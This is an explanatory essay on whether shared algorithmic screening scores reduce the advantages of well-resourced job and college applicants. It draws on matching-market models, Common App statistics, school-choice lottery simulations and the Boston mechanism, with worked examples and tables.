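# Does Shared Algorithmic Screening Reduce the Advantages of Well-Resourced Applicants?

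## Shared scores, separate scores and the claim about advantage

Algorithmic screening is the use of software to sort people who apply for jobs, college places or loans. When many institutions rely on the same software, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and most of them regard it as a risk. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, both at MIT, suggest that it may also have a benefit, because it can weaken the position of applicants who have the money, time and know-how to take advantage of a system in which every institution judges differently.

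Institutions use screening software when applicants far outnumber places. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined four years of records from pymetrics, which supplied such software to 156 employers, and found that the average position drew 2,404 applications. The software scored each application between 0 and 1. It labelled the roughly 42% that scored below 0.5 "do not recommend", and hiring managers were unlikely to consider those applications further.

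This kind of score is an estimate of an applicant's suitability, meaning how well that person would do if accepted. The institution cannot observe suitability in advance and has to infer it from grades, a résumé, an interview or a test. The inference is somewhat wrong for everyone, and some applicants score above their true suitability while others score below it. The cutoff is the lowest score that an institution accepts once it has filled its places. An error of a few points can decide the outcome for anyone near the cutoff.

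When several institutions choose from the same pool, it matters whether they all make the same errors. In a monoculture, many decision-makers judge applicants with the same algorithm or score. In a polyculture, each uses its own method, and in the simplest models errors are independent across methods. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models both cases. An applicant has suitability v. Under monoculture, every institution sees the same estimate, v + X, where X is a single random error. Under polyculture, institution f sees v + X_f, where X_f is drawn independently for each institution. Applicants outnumber places, every institution fills its places, and applicants take the offer they like best. In the basic model, the institutions are alike and end up with a common cutoff P. An applicant therefore gets a place under monoculture if v + X is above P, and under polyculture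 if the highest of the separate estimates is above P.

P differs between the two systems. Suppose two institutions together have room for half of all applicants, and everyone is equally suitable and applies to both. With a shared score, 50% of applicants have to pass. With separate scores, everyone has two chances to pass, so each institution can pass only about 29%, because 71% then fail at each and 0.71 × 0.71, or about half, fail at both. The same number of people get places in either system, but the choice of system affects who they are and which institution each of them attends.

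Most real markets lie between these extremes. In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025) model markets in which an applicant's rank at one college predicts their rank at another to varying degrees. When many colleges use the same standardized test, their rankings become more alike, though perhaps more so for some groups than for others. If colleges' scores agree more closely for one group than for another, members of that group are more likely to end up with no place at all, because a bad score at one college tends to come with bad scores at the others. This is true even when each college, taken alone, ranks the two groups fairly.

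Institutions can also reach similar judgments using different products. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had language models from ten providers choose between pairs of synthetic job candidates in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The post-trained models agreed with one another much more, and the rate of systemic exclusion, in which every model rejects the same applicant, rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of the same risk in hiring. Agreement does not prove shared error, since two perfect judges would always agree. Bone and colleagues think much of the convergence comes from the models giving more weight to skills and college majors. Separate tools behave like a shared score to the extent that they make the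 same mistakes about equally suitable people.

### Forms, scores and assignment

A shared score is easy to confuse with two other ways of centralizing admissions or hiring.

One is the shared application form. The Common App lets American high school students fill in a single application and send it to many colleges. In *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) count 1,527,328 first-year applicants, who sent 10,786,782 applications to 1,146 member institutions, an average of 7.06 each. The form makes it easier to apply to another college, but each college still reads the file in its own way and makes its own decision.

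In pymetrics' records, some clients do share a score, though fewer than the company's reach might suggest. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics trains a model for each client by comparing their play with that of at least 50 of the client's current employees. Twelve of the games are common to all positions, and the company reuses a person's results for 330 days. Most of its clients therefore share data about the applicant but score it by different rules. But 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an applicant rejected by such a model at one company is also rejected at any other company that uses it.

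Central assignment uses a single procedure to place applicants, based on their ranked choices and the institutions' criteria. New American doctors get residency training this way. *How does the matching algorithm work?*, from the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), explains that the procedure tries to place an applicant in the first program on their list, then the second, and so on, until it finds a tentative place or the list runs out. The tentative places become final once the procedure has considered every applicant's list. *Largest Match Day on record* (2026), from the American Medical Association (AMA), reports that the 2026 round offered 44,344 positions and that 48,050 of the 53,373 registered applicants submitted a certified list. Each hospital in this system ranks candidates itself, so the central procedure uses separate judgments.

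Central assignment can use either shared or separate scores. Some school-choice systems that break ties by lottery give each child one number that counts at every school, while others draw a new number for each school. The placement procedure can be the same in both cases, but only the single number has the effect of a shared score.

### Why monoculture has a bad name

The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each can use either a private ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under fairly mild conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever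 its rival does, but the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their private rankings. When both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire, whereas an independent ranking would add new information.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms and found a limit on this loss. They proved that firms acting in their own interest still secure at least half of the best achievable total value, provided that the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. They call this result reassuring. It rules out a collapse, but it still allows a loss of half the value, which is not small.

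Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, have a different worry, that one system used across a whole sector can shut the same applicant out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. Neither that concern nor the two-firm result involves comparing rich and poor applicants who would do the job equally well.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim about advantage arose in a defense of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan consider several objections to monoculture, including that it leaves people too little room to improve their prospects. They write that they had not seen this objection in print but had often heard it in conversation. After a rejection, an applicant can ordinarily learn from the experience, rewrite the application, practice for interviews and approach the next firm with better odds. Applicants lose this chance if a central platform scores everyone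 once and for all, or if firms share their scores with each other.

Part of their answer is that the objection applies only to a crude tool that scores people on traits they cannot change. A better tool would respond to education and other things that people can change through effort. They also cite Peng and Garg's finding that sending more applications helps under polyculture but not under monoculture, and add that the people who can send more tend to be wealthier.

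Hedden and Raghavan also give an example from college admissions. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half only the ACT, the two standard American entrance tests. Most students prepare for one test and apply to the colleges that take it. A student with enough energy or money can prepare for both and compete in two separate pools, each of which excludes many rivals. If every college instead accepts either test, everyone competes for every college, and the student who prepared for both no longer gains from entering two pools. Some of the advantage remains, however. Hedden and Raghavan assume that students submit the better of their two results, so a student who prepares for both tests still has two chances at a high score.

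They conclude only that monoculture can in some contexts reduce "unfair advantages enjoyed by those with the resources to navigate a fragmented polyculture". They say the relationship between monoculture and strategic behavior "cannot be reduced to a single directional statement", because a single score also gives everyone the same target, which may reward gaming, that is, raising one's score without becoming more suitable. They also grant that the people with time to spare are not always the privileged ones, since someone out of work may have more hours for applications, and more reason to use them, than someone with a job. Their argument only has to show that considerations of this sort give no compelling reason to prefer polyculture, and a mixed picture is enough for that. It is harder to establish whether shared scoring does reduce the advantages of the well-resourced, and by how much.

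### What resources buy

In the cutoff model, an applicant gets a place if v + X_f is above the cutoff P_f for at least one institution f they apply to. Resources can change each part of this condition, so we can sort the advantages by which part they change.

Well-resourced applicants can apply to more places. Every application takes time and often requires a fee, which Peng and Garg note was as much as $100 for American colleges in the 2022–2023 season. A family that can easily afford the fees can send fifteen applications where another sends four.

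Well-resourced applicants can also choose institutions better without applying to more of them. A counselor, a parent who went through the same process or a friend inside a company may know which institution has a low cutoff this year, which one values the applicant's strengths, and which test or deadline offers better odds. Two people who each send five applications can have very different chances if only one knows where to send them.

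Finally, resources can raise the score itself, through tutoring, practice tests, paid résumé editing or years of better schooling. Some of this raises v by making the applicant more suitable, and some is gaming, which raises the estimate without changing v. A tutor may well do both, and it is hard to tell from the score how much of each took place.

A shared score makes all the errors X_f identical, which directly affects the value of a longer list. It does not by itself make the cutoffs equal, and it does not stop anyone from paying for a higher score.

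### Two ways to measure the advantage

Whether an advantage has shrunk depends on which applicants one compares. Let "success" mean getting a place at any institution. The gap at equal suitability compares people who would do equally well in the place and differ only in their resources:

Pr(success | suitability v, well-resourced) − Pr(success | suitability v, poorly resourced)

The overall gap compares the two groups as they are, including whatever differences in suitability their upbringing and schooling have produced:

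Pr(success | well-resourced) − Pr(success | poorly resourced)

These can move in opposite directions. Consider an invented example in which 200 applicants, half of them well-resourced, compete for 100 places. Among the well-resourced, 70 are strong candidates and 30 are weaker. Among the poorly resourced, 30 are strong and 70 are weaker. At first the institutions judge applicants separately and rather inaccurately, in a way that favors people who can apply widely. Then they adopt a shared score that separates strong from weaker candidates more sharply and gives no benefit for resources as such.

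| Applicants | Number | Places, separate scores | Places, shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced, strong | 70 | 42 (60%) | 56 (80%) |
| Well-resourced, weaker | 30 | 15 (50%) | 6 (20%) |
| Poorly resourced, strong | 30 | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
| Poorly resourced, weaker | 70 | 28 (40%) | 14 (20%) |
| All well-resourced | 100 | 57 | 62 |
| All poorly resourced | 100 | 43 | 38 |

Under separate scores, a well-resourced applicant is 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than an equally suitable but poorly resourced one, whether both are strong or both are weaker. Under the shared score, that difference is zero, but the overall gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced applicants grows from 14 points to 24.

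The overall gap is the sum of two parts. The first is the gap between equally suitable applicants, averaged over the well-resourced group. The second comes from the groups' different shares of strong candidates, and equals the 40-point difference in those shares multiplied by how much being strong raises a poorly resourced applicant's chance. Under separate scores, being strong raises that chance by 10 points, so the second part is 4 points. Adding the 10-point gap at equal suitability gives an overall gap of 14 points. Under the shared score, being strong raises the chance by 60 points, so the second part is 24 points, which is the whole gap because the first part is zero.

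The example depends on the shared score being more accurate than the separate scores combined, and it may not be. Peng and Garg prove that separate scores together pick out the most suitable applicants almost perfectly when there are many institutions, very large errors are rare enough, and everyone can apply everywhere. Under those conditions, moving to one imperfect score would make selection less accurate, and the overall gap could narrow for that reason alone. If the shared score were pure chance, every applicant in the table would have a 50% chance and both gaps would vanish, but institutions could not use the score to identify suitable applicants.

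Hedden and Raghavan's phrase about resources to "navigate" a fragmented system best fits the gap at equal suitability, because it refers to what people gain from navigating the system rather than what made them strong candidates. Someone who thinks unequal schooling is itself unjust will look at the overall gap, and by that measure the poorly resourced applicants in the table were better off before the change.

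## The advantage of sending more applications

Equally suitable applicants can differ widely in how many applications they send. Peng and Garg extended their model to compare how much sending more applications helps under a shared score and under separate scores. Part of Hedden and Raghavan's claim depends on the result.

### The model

In Peng and Garg's model, institutions see only the sum of an applicant's suitability, v, and an error, X. The institutions are the same size, and applicants rank them at random, so no institution is more popular than another.

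The outcome is a stable matching, meaning no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to what they have. When the pool of applicants is very large, as it is here, a stable matching can always be described by cutoffs at which every institution is exactly full. Because the institutions are alike, they share one cutoff, P.

Applicants also differ in k, the number of applications they can send. Peng and Garg assign k at random, without regard to suitability, and assume that each applicant applies to his or her k favorite institutions. Nobody gains by choosing differently, because the cutoffs are equal and a less attractive institution is no easier to enter.

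An applicant passes at an institution if v + X is above P, or in other words if the error X is larger than P − v. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. With a shared score there is only one error, so the chance of a place is

1 − F(P − v)

however many applications the person sends. With separate scores, the applicant fails at any one institution with probability F(P − v), and fails at all k of them with probability F(P − v)^k. The chance of a place is therefore

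1 − F(P − v)^k

which grows with k. This is Peng and Garg's Theorem 3: among people of the same suitability, sending more applications makes no difference to the chance of a place under monoculture and raises it under polyculture. The exceptions under polyculture are people so strong that no error could sink them and people so weak that no error could save them. The theorem holds whether the shared score is more accurate than the separate ones or less.

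In an earlier version of the paper, Peng and Garg point out that under a shared score, applicants need to apply only to their favorite institution, because every other institution would make the same decision about them.

The cutoff P has a different value in each formula and is always lower under monoculture, where extra applications do not give anyone extra chances to pass. People who send one application get one chance in either system, but they face a lower cutoff when the score is shared. A shared score therefore moves places from people who apply widely to people who do not.

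### A worked example

Suppose all applicants are equally suitable, half apply once and half apply ten times, and there are places for half of all applicants. Under one shared score, everyone has a 50% chance of getting a place.

Under separate scores, let p be the chance that any one application passes. People who apply once succeed with probability p, and people who apply ten times succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. These two chances must average one half for the places to fill exactly, which gives

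p = (1 − p)^10

The solution is about 0.165, so an applicant who applies once has a 16.5% chance of a place, and an equally suitable applicant who applies ten times has an 83.5% chance.

Many markets have more than one score but fewer scores than employers. If three vendors, each with a single score, serve all the employers, and the ten applications reach all three vendors, the condition becomes p = (1 − p)^3. If the vendors have equal market shares, ten applications sent at random will reach all three about 95% of the time. The chances under this condition are about 32% and 68%.

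| Independent scores that ten applications reach | Chance with one application | Chance with ten applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 83.5% |

Going from ten scores to three removes a little under half of the 67-point gap. Even with only two scores, a gap of almost 24 points remains. A market can therefore become quite concentrated before most of the advantage of applying widely disappears. A market may also have more scores than vendors, since a company like pymetrics can build a different model for each client.

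Most of the benefit of extra applications comes early. With ten independent scores, a second application raises a person's chance from 16.5% to 30%, about as much as going from ten applications to twenty would. People who can manage only one or two applications lose the most under separate scores.

The benefit also depends on other applicants not sending more applications too. If the people who apply once started applying ten times, the cutoff would rise until each application had only a 6.7% chance of success, and everyone would be back at a 50% chance overall while sending ten applications each. Peng and Garg count this pressure to apply everywhere as a separate drawback of polyculture.

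Sending more applications can outweigh being better suited. Someone who applies to ten institutions with a 15% chance at each will get at least one place about 80% of the time, so they are more likely to get a place than a stronger applicant who applies to only one with a 30% chance. This also harms institutions, because their separate scores together pick out the best people less reliably when some people apply to many more places than others.

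### What the simulations add

Peng and Garg also simulated markets in which some institutions are more popular than others. Their simulations had 1,000 applicants and 10 firms with 50 places each, so half of the applicants got a place. How much an applicant liked a firm depended on the firm's general quality, its distance from the applicant and the applicant's own taste. Peng and Garg could vary preferences from purely random to largely shared by changing the weights on quality and distance. Each applicant could apply to between 1 and 10 firms.

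When applicants agree on which firms are best, it is no longer obvious where someone with few applications should send them. Peng and Garg could not work out the best strategy for such markets, so they tried two simple ones, applying to favorite firms and applying to firms picked at random. The second roughly imitates the common advice to mix ambitious and safe choices.

They then compared applicants who could send 6 to 10 applications with those who could send 1 to 5. Applicants who could send more had a larger advantage when firms scored separately than when firms shared a score, for every combination of weights and under both strategies. This supports the direction of Theorem 3 in less idealized markets, but it does not show that the advantage under a shared score stays at zero.

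Peng and Garg also ran a test that replaced the random errors with those of real prediction models. They took American census data, treated people earning more than $50,000 as suitable, and trained simple models that each predicted this from two facts about a person. Five firms with 1,000 places each then used either the same model or five different ones. Peng and Garg measured accuracy as the share of accepted applicants who were suitable. When applicants could apply to anywhere from one to five firms instead of all five, accuracy in the Texas data changed by an average of 1.54% with different models and 0.056% with a shared model. In California the figures were 0.58% and 0.061%. The test measures how well firms choose, which is only indirect evidence of what applicants gain, and Peng and Garg call the income task a toy example.

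### Where the assumptions matter

The result that extra applications are worthless under a shared score depends on all institutions having the same cutoff. Suppose there are 400 equally suitable applicants and two colleges, A and B, with 100 places each. Every applicant prefers A. Half can apply to both colleges and half to only one.

Suppose first that everyone who applies to only one college applies to A. College A takes a quarter of its 400 applicants, so it takes a quarter of those who applied once and of those who applied to both. College B can then fill its places only with people who applied to both. Those people have a 75% chance of a place, against 25% for people who applied once. These chances, and so the advantage of applying to both, are the same whether or not the colleges share a score, because people who never applied to B cannot compete for its places.

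Now suppose that the people who apply once split evenly between A and B. With separate scores, those who apply once have a 38% chance and those who apply to both have a 62% chance. With a shared score, the chances are 44% and 56%. Sharing a score cuts the gap by about half, from 24 points to 11. Some gap remains because a second application still helps someone whose score is too low for A but high enough for B.

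A further assumption is that separate judgments have independent errors. In practice, ten employers who read the same résumé will often be misled by the same things in it. In the market where half apply once and half apply ten times, the chances become about 28% and 72%, instead of 16.5% and 83.5%, if errors are normally distributed and half of their variance is common to all ten employers. The gap is then about 45 points instead of 67, so there is less of an advantage that a shared score could remove.

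In Peng and Garg's model, institutions can also assess everyone who applies and keep making offers down their list until they are full. An employer that can interview only six people for a job cannot do this. If many employers use the same score, they may all invite the same few people, and some employers will be left with no one once those people have accepted other offers. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion in a footnote, as a small caveat to their point that monoculture leaves the number of jobs unchanged.

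Congestion also restores some of the advantage of applying to many employers. When interviews are limited, a person with a middling score gets one only where few stronger people happened to apply. Nobody can predict where that will be, so applying to ten such employers gives ten chances of finding one. Luck also matters when each employer has only one vacancy, because the score needed to get the job then varies by chance between employers. Peng and Garg's model averages out this luck. They acknowledge that it misses the randomness of markets where each institution has few places, so it fits a large university better than a small firm hiring one accountant.

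### When the score is shared for only some applicants

The discussion so far has assumed that a shared score applies to every applicant or to none. Castera and colleagues' model covers the cases in between by allowing colleges' scores to agree more closely for one group of applicants than for another.

When colleges' scores for one group agree more closely, cutoffs fall for everyone and more people in every group get their first choice. However, more members of that group end up with no place, because the lower cutoffs don't make up for the loss of independent second chances. Members of the other groups gain in every respect, so an applicant does best when colleges judge them independently but agree about everyone else.

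Using a shared score for one group and separate scores for another can disadvantage the first group as much as sending fewer applications would. Suppose that all applicants are equally suitable and all apply to the same two colleges, which together have places for half of them. The colleges use a shared score for one group and separate scores for the other. Each college passes the same share of both groups, so neither college looks unfair, but the first group has a 38% chance of a place and the second has a 62% chance. The table gives the same figures for someone who applies once competing with someone whose applications receive two independent scores, because a second application judged by the same score adds nothing. With ten colleges instead of two, the chances would be 16.5% and 83.5%, even though everyone had sent ten applications.

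The claim that shared scoring reduces advantage requires the score to apply to rich and poor applicants alike. The claim has a serious problem if well-resourced applicants can get a separate review from each institution while everyone else passes through the common tool. Poorly resourced applicants would then lose their extra chances while well-resourced applicants kept theirs, so adopting the tool could widen the gap between equally suitable rich and poor applicants.

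Disadvantaged applicants are sometimes the ones whose scores agree less. Castera and colleagues point to school admissions in Chile, where children get priority at a school that a sibling attends. In 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6% of other students. Since the priority normally counts at only one school, it makes a student's standing differ more from school to school. Optional admissions tests could have a similar effect. Hughes and colleagues report that Common App applicants who were eligible for a fee waiver or lived in poorer areas were less likely to submit a test score in 2025–2026. Colleges therefore have less information in common about these applicants, which should make their results at different colleges less alike, although leaving out a score may also lower their chances at each college.

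Castera and colleagues' results hold only if cutoffs fall as agreement rises. They prove that this always happens with two colleges, and with any number of colleges that are equally large and equally popular. They also simulated 324 settings with three colleges, and in 38 of them one cutoff rose at some point as agreement increased. These rises were tiny compared with the overall fall, and occurred when one college had many more places and less demand than the others.

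### Who sends many applications

Whether this favors the rich depends on who applies widely. Peng and Garg link long application lists to wealth with a single figure from Common App. Applicants who sent 15 or more applications were about two and a half times as likely to attend a private high school as those who sent fewer than five. *First-year applications per applicant* (Kim, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports this figure from a study of about 1.2 million applicants in the 2021–2022 season. Other figures in the same brief make the link between long lists and wealth less simple.

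| Share of applicants who... | Sent fewer than 5 applications | Sent 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a private high school | 8% | 20% |
| Received a Common App fee waiver | 22% | 47% |
| Were not US citizens | 9% | 23% |
| Reported an SAT or equivalent ACT score of 1400 or higher | 8% | 28% |
| Applied at least once through early decision | 5% | 30% |

Applicants who send many applications include many students from low-income families and many from private schools. Only 7% of all applicants sent 15 or more applications, and nearly half of those had a fee waiver, a common stand-in for low income. Combining these shares with those for applicants who sent fewer implies that about 13% of fee-waiver recipients sent 15 or more, compared with about 5% of applicants without a waiver. Among private school students the figure was also about 13%, compared with about 6% for everyone else.

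For American colleges at least, this weakens Hedden and Raghavan's remark that those who can submit more applications tend to be wealthier. It does not refute the remark, because fee waivers are part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that removing a fee, which averages around $50 at colleges that charge one, removes a reason to apply to fewer places. Poorer students also have their own reason to apply widely, because colleges calculate financial aid differently and the surest way to compare real costs is to get into several. The figures might be closer to what Hedden and Raghavan expect if there were no waivers, but as things stand, a shared score would take an advantage away from many low-income students as well as from private school students.

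The brief shows who sends many applications but not how much it helps them, because colleges do not tell Common App whom they admit. Even with that data, a simple comparison of success rates would mislead. People with high test scores send more applications, whereas in Peng and Garg's model the number of applications is unrelated to suitability. People who send the most applications also apply to more selective colleges. The average admission rate was 24% at colleges whose typical applicant had applied to 12 or more places, compared with 75% at colleges whose typical applicant had applied to fewer than 8.

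The average number of applications per person rose from 4.63 in 2013–2014 to 6.22 in 2021–2022, and has since passed 7. Hughes and colleagues also found that the number of applicants reporting eligibility for a fee waiver grew by 165% between 2016–2017 and 2025–2026, compared with 39% for other applicants.

### One lottery number or many

School-choice lotteries, which decide among applicants with equal priority, are the closest real-world parallel to shared and separate scores. Single tie-breaking gives each student one number that all schools use, like a shared score. Under multiple tie-breaking, each student gets a new number at each school, which works like separate scores. A lottery number is like a score that consists entirely of error, so it is a good model of what happens among equally suitable applicants.

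In *Lottery Design for School Choice* (2023), Nick Arnosti studied students who list different numbers of schools. Students with short lists are more likely to get a place when all schools share a single lottery, and students with long lists are more likely to get one when each school holds its own. This agrees with Peng and Garg, although Arnosti also allows schools to differ in popularity and size. A single lottery gives more students their first choice, but separate lotteries often place more students overall. The total can change because students with short lists may not get a place even though other schools have places left, which cannot happen in Peng and Garg's model.

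Chile's school system gives students a separate lottery number for each application. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) simulated giving each student a single number instead, using the lists that 124,492 high school applicants had submitted in the 2024–2025 cycle. The share who got their first choice rose from 53.94% to 56.12%, but the share left without a place also rose, by 0.39 percentage points, or roughly 500 students. The single number did better at giving students one of their top three choices, and separate numbers did slightly better from the fourth choice on, where new draws give students further chances. These effects are much smaller than those in the worked example. Chilean schools apply several priorities before they turn to the lottery, and most applicants get a place either way.

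New York City gives each student a single lottery number. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated the city's high school admissions, using preferences reconstructed from published totals. Among the tenth of students with the best lottery numbers, 1.5% got no place, compared with 44.1% of the tenth with the worst. Longer lists helped in the simulation, although under Peng and Garg's assumptions they would not help a student with a bad number. When every student had to list at least 15 programs, the share who got a place rose from 83.7% to 90.0%. Students with the best numbers gained little, but among those in the eighth tenth, who had fairly bad numbers, the share rose by 12.2 percentage points. New York's programs differ greatly in popularity, so a number that is not good enough for one program can be good enough for another.

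The longer lists gave about 4,450 more students a place, but about 4,300 fewer students got one of their top three choices, because students who would otherwise have dropped out of the competition took places that others wanted more.

New York no longer limits the number of schools a student can list. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026) point out in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* that students still cannot rank hundreds of schools, because researching each one takes time. In their simulation, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues lengthened the short lists by adding the programs each student would actually have liked next best, which they call a best case. A family that has not had time to research those programs would have to guess which ones to add.

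## The advantage of knowing where and how to apply

Applicants can also gain an advantage by knowing where and how to apply. Hedden and Raghavan use the example of the two American entrance tests to show how a common standard can remove this advantage. Adding numbers to the example shows how much of the advantage remains.

### Two tests, two pools

In the example, half of all colleges at first accept only the SAT and half accept only the ACT. Later, every college accepts either. Suppose 1,000 equally suitable students compete for 500 places, 250 at each kind of college. Of these students, 600 prepare only for the SAT, 200 only for the ACT and 200 for both. Students apply to every college that accepts a test they have taken, and those with offers from both kinds of college are equally likely to prefer either kind.

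When colleges accept either of the two tests, students submit their better result. Taking the second test gives a student another chance at a high score if the tests' errors are independent, but if the errors are the same, the student reaches the same percentile on both.

| Prepared for | Same errors, separate pools | Same errors, either test accepted | Independent errors, separate pools | Independent errors, either test accepted |
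|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT only | 36% | 50% | 34% | 45% |
| ACT only | 71% | 50% | 68% | 45% |
| Both | 71% | 50% | 79% | 70% |

As Hedden and Raghavan suggest, the advantage of preparing for both tests disappears when the tests make the same errors. The advantage existed only because the ACT colleges had as many places as the SAT colleges but half as many applicants. A student who knew this could have prepared for the ACT alone, at less expense, and had the same 71% chance.

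When the errors are independent, students who prepare for both tests keep a 25-percentage-point lead over everyone else in their chance of a place. If the two pools had also been equally crowded, with 400 students preparing for each test alone, the reform would have left those chances unchanged at 45% for students with one test and 70% for students with both. It would still have given students with one test a wider choice of colleges. Averaging a student's two results, instead of taking the better one, would remove the remaining lead in this example if errors are symmetric.

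### A uniform procedure that rewards strategy

Even when every institution judges applicants in the same way, applicants who understand the placement procedure can have an advantage. Between 1999 and 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 children to public schools by a method that economists call the Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance. Each family submitted a ranked list of schools. In the first round, each school considered only the children who had listed it first and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. Those admissions were final. Rejected children were then considered for their second choices, which might already be full, and so on down their lists.

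Suppose three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Three families like North best, South next and East least. The schools rank their children by the same score, with Ana first, Ben second and Chloe third. If every family lists the schools honestly, Ana goes to North, Ben to South and Chloe to East.

Chloe's parents realize she has no chance at North, so they list South first. In the first round, Ana and Ben apply to North, which takes Ana. Chloe is the only applicant to South and gets in. Ben then tries South, but it is full, so he goes to East, the school all three families like least. He has a higher score than Chloe at every school, but he lost the place at South because his parents listed their true preferences. If they had also put South first, he would have got in ahead of Chloe.

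Deferred acceptance prevents this by keeping every place tentative until the end, as the medical residency match does. South holds a place for Chloe at first, but when North rejects Ben and he applies to South, the school compares them and keeps Ben. Chloe ends up at East, as she would have with an honest list. Economists call deferred acceptance strategy-proof for families because none can do better by misstating its preferences, whatever other families do, provided that it can list as many schools as it likes.

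Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, proved a general version of what happens to Ben. They divided families into sincere ones, who always list their true preferences, and sophisticated ones, who choose the list that works best given everyone else's. When every sophisticated family does this, the Boston mechanism produces the same outcome as a stable matching in which sincere children lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice. There may be several such outcomes, and in the one sophisticated families like best, each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

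Sophisticated families therefore have a reason to keep the Boston mechanism and to hope that other families stay sincere. In the same model, a sincere family that becomes sophisticated does at least as well as before, while the families who were already sophisticated do no better and may do worse. Some sincere families also benefit from the Boston mechanism, because listing a school first puts them ahead of other sincere families who listed it lower.

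Families in Boston differed in this way. Pathak and Sönmez cite data from 2000 to 2004 showing that nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those students got into none of the schools they listed. Meanwhile, the West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, met regularly to discuss strategy. Che, Grenet and He (2025) recount in *Allocating Students to Schools* that at one meeting the group recommended either putting an undersubscribed school first or following a popular first choice with a "safe" second one.

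Boston switched to deferred acceptance for the 2005–2006 school year. Its planning team argued that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategize or do it badly. The leader of a parents' group opposed the change at a public hearing and asked the city to instead give parents more resources to make an informed choice.

### When honesty pays

Pathak and Sönmez assume that each school ranks all children without ties and that families know the ranking. In practice, schools often put many children in the same priority class and break ties by lottery after families have submitted their lists. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018), in *Playing on a Level Field*, showed that sincere families can do better than sophisticated ones under such lotteries.

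In their simplest example, three students compete for two schools with one place each. All three value the better school at 3 and the other at 2, and a lottery breaks all ties. If all three are sophisticated, each lists the better school first 80% of the time and can expect a value of about 1.67. Suppose instead that one student is sincere, and the other two know that this student will list the better school first. They then list it first only 60% of the time. The sincere student faces less competition and can expect 1.8, while the other two can expect 1.6 each.

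This works only if other families know, or at least suspect, that the student is sincere. If those families' beliefs stay the same, strategizing can only help the student. Babaioff and colleagues therefore apply the result to groups that others can recognize, such as the families in a particular neighborhood. The effect also requires uncertainty about who will get a place. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ben's honesty does not deter Ana from applying to North because she knows she has priority there.

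Babaioff and colleagues proved that both effects persist in large random markets, as long as a second choice is worth more than two thirds as much as a first choice. Some students would do better if they were sincere, and others would do better if they were sophisticated. Some students of each type prefer the Boston mechanism, and others prefer deferred acceptance. The fractions of students in these groups may be small, but they do not shrink to zero as the market grows. The field studies they cite had mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, both types gained from the Boston mechanism and sophisticated families gained more, while a study of one Beijing neighborhood found that sincere families gained more.

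Babaioff and colleagues' results are qualitatively the same whether each school runs its own lottery or all schools share one. Using the same lottery number at every school therefore does not by itself make honest and strategic families equal under the Boston mechanism. Whether families can predict where they stand matters more. If they learn a shared score before they submit their lists, they are in the situation Pathak and Sönmez describe, but if they learn it afterwards, the score works more like a lottery.

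People may not think rewarding strategy is unfair. In *Fair Procedures with Naive Agents* (König, Kübler and colleagues, 2019), groups of eight people competed for school places worth between 4 and 12 euros. All the schools used the same ranking of players, and the computer forced two players in each group to list their true preferences. In the first experiment, these two ranked second and third. If everyone else played well, they each ended up with 4 euros under the Boston mechanism, instead of the 10 and 8 euros their ranks would have earned. Participants then voted on whether to use the Boston mechanism or assign places by rank.

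Most people who knew their rank voted for whichever system paid them more. Among people who voted before learning their rank, 46% chose the Boston mechanism, 13% chose assignment by rank and the rest abstained. In a second experiment, players earned their ranks in a counting task, and 96 spectators with no money at stake voted on the system for another group. Among the spectators, 46% chose the Boston mechanism and 38% chose assignment by rank. Many who preferred the Boston mechanism thought people who played well deserved more. However, the disadvantaged players had lost their freedom to choose because of a rule in the experiment. The spectators might have voted differently if the ability to play well had depended on family money.

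### Deciding whether to send a test score

American college admissions have no central assignment procedure, but in recent years applicants have faced another strategic choice, whether to submit test scores. When the pandemic closed test centers in 2020, hundreds of colleges made SAT and ACT scores optional, and applicants had to guess whether a score would help or hurt them. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023), which examined applications to 50 major colleges for entry in fall 2021, found that applicants withheld low scores and disclosed high ones. They also considered their other academic results and how selective each college was.

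The same test score can be more impressive from one applicant than from another. Dartmouth College judges scores against the applicant's school and neighborhood, so 1400 out of 1600 is more impressive from a school where few students score that high. Most applicants do not know how this adjustment works. They can see that the median score at Dartmouth was about 1520 and that three quarters of students scored at least 1440, which makes 1400 look too low to submit.

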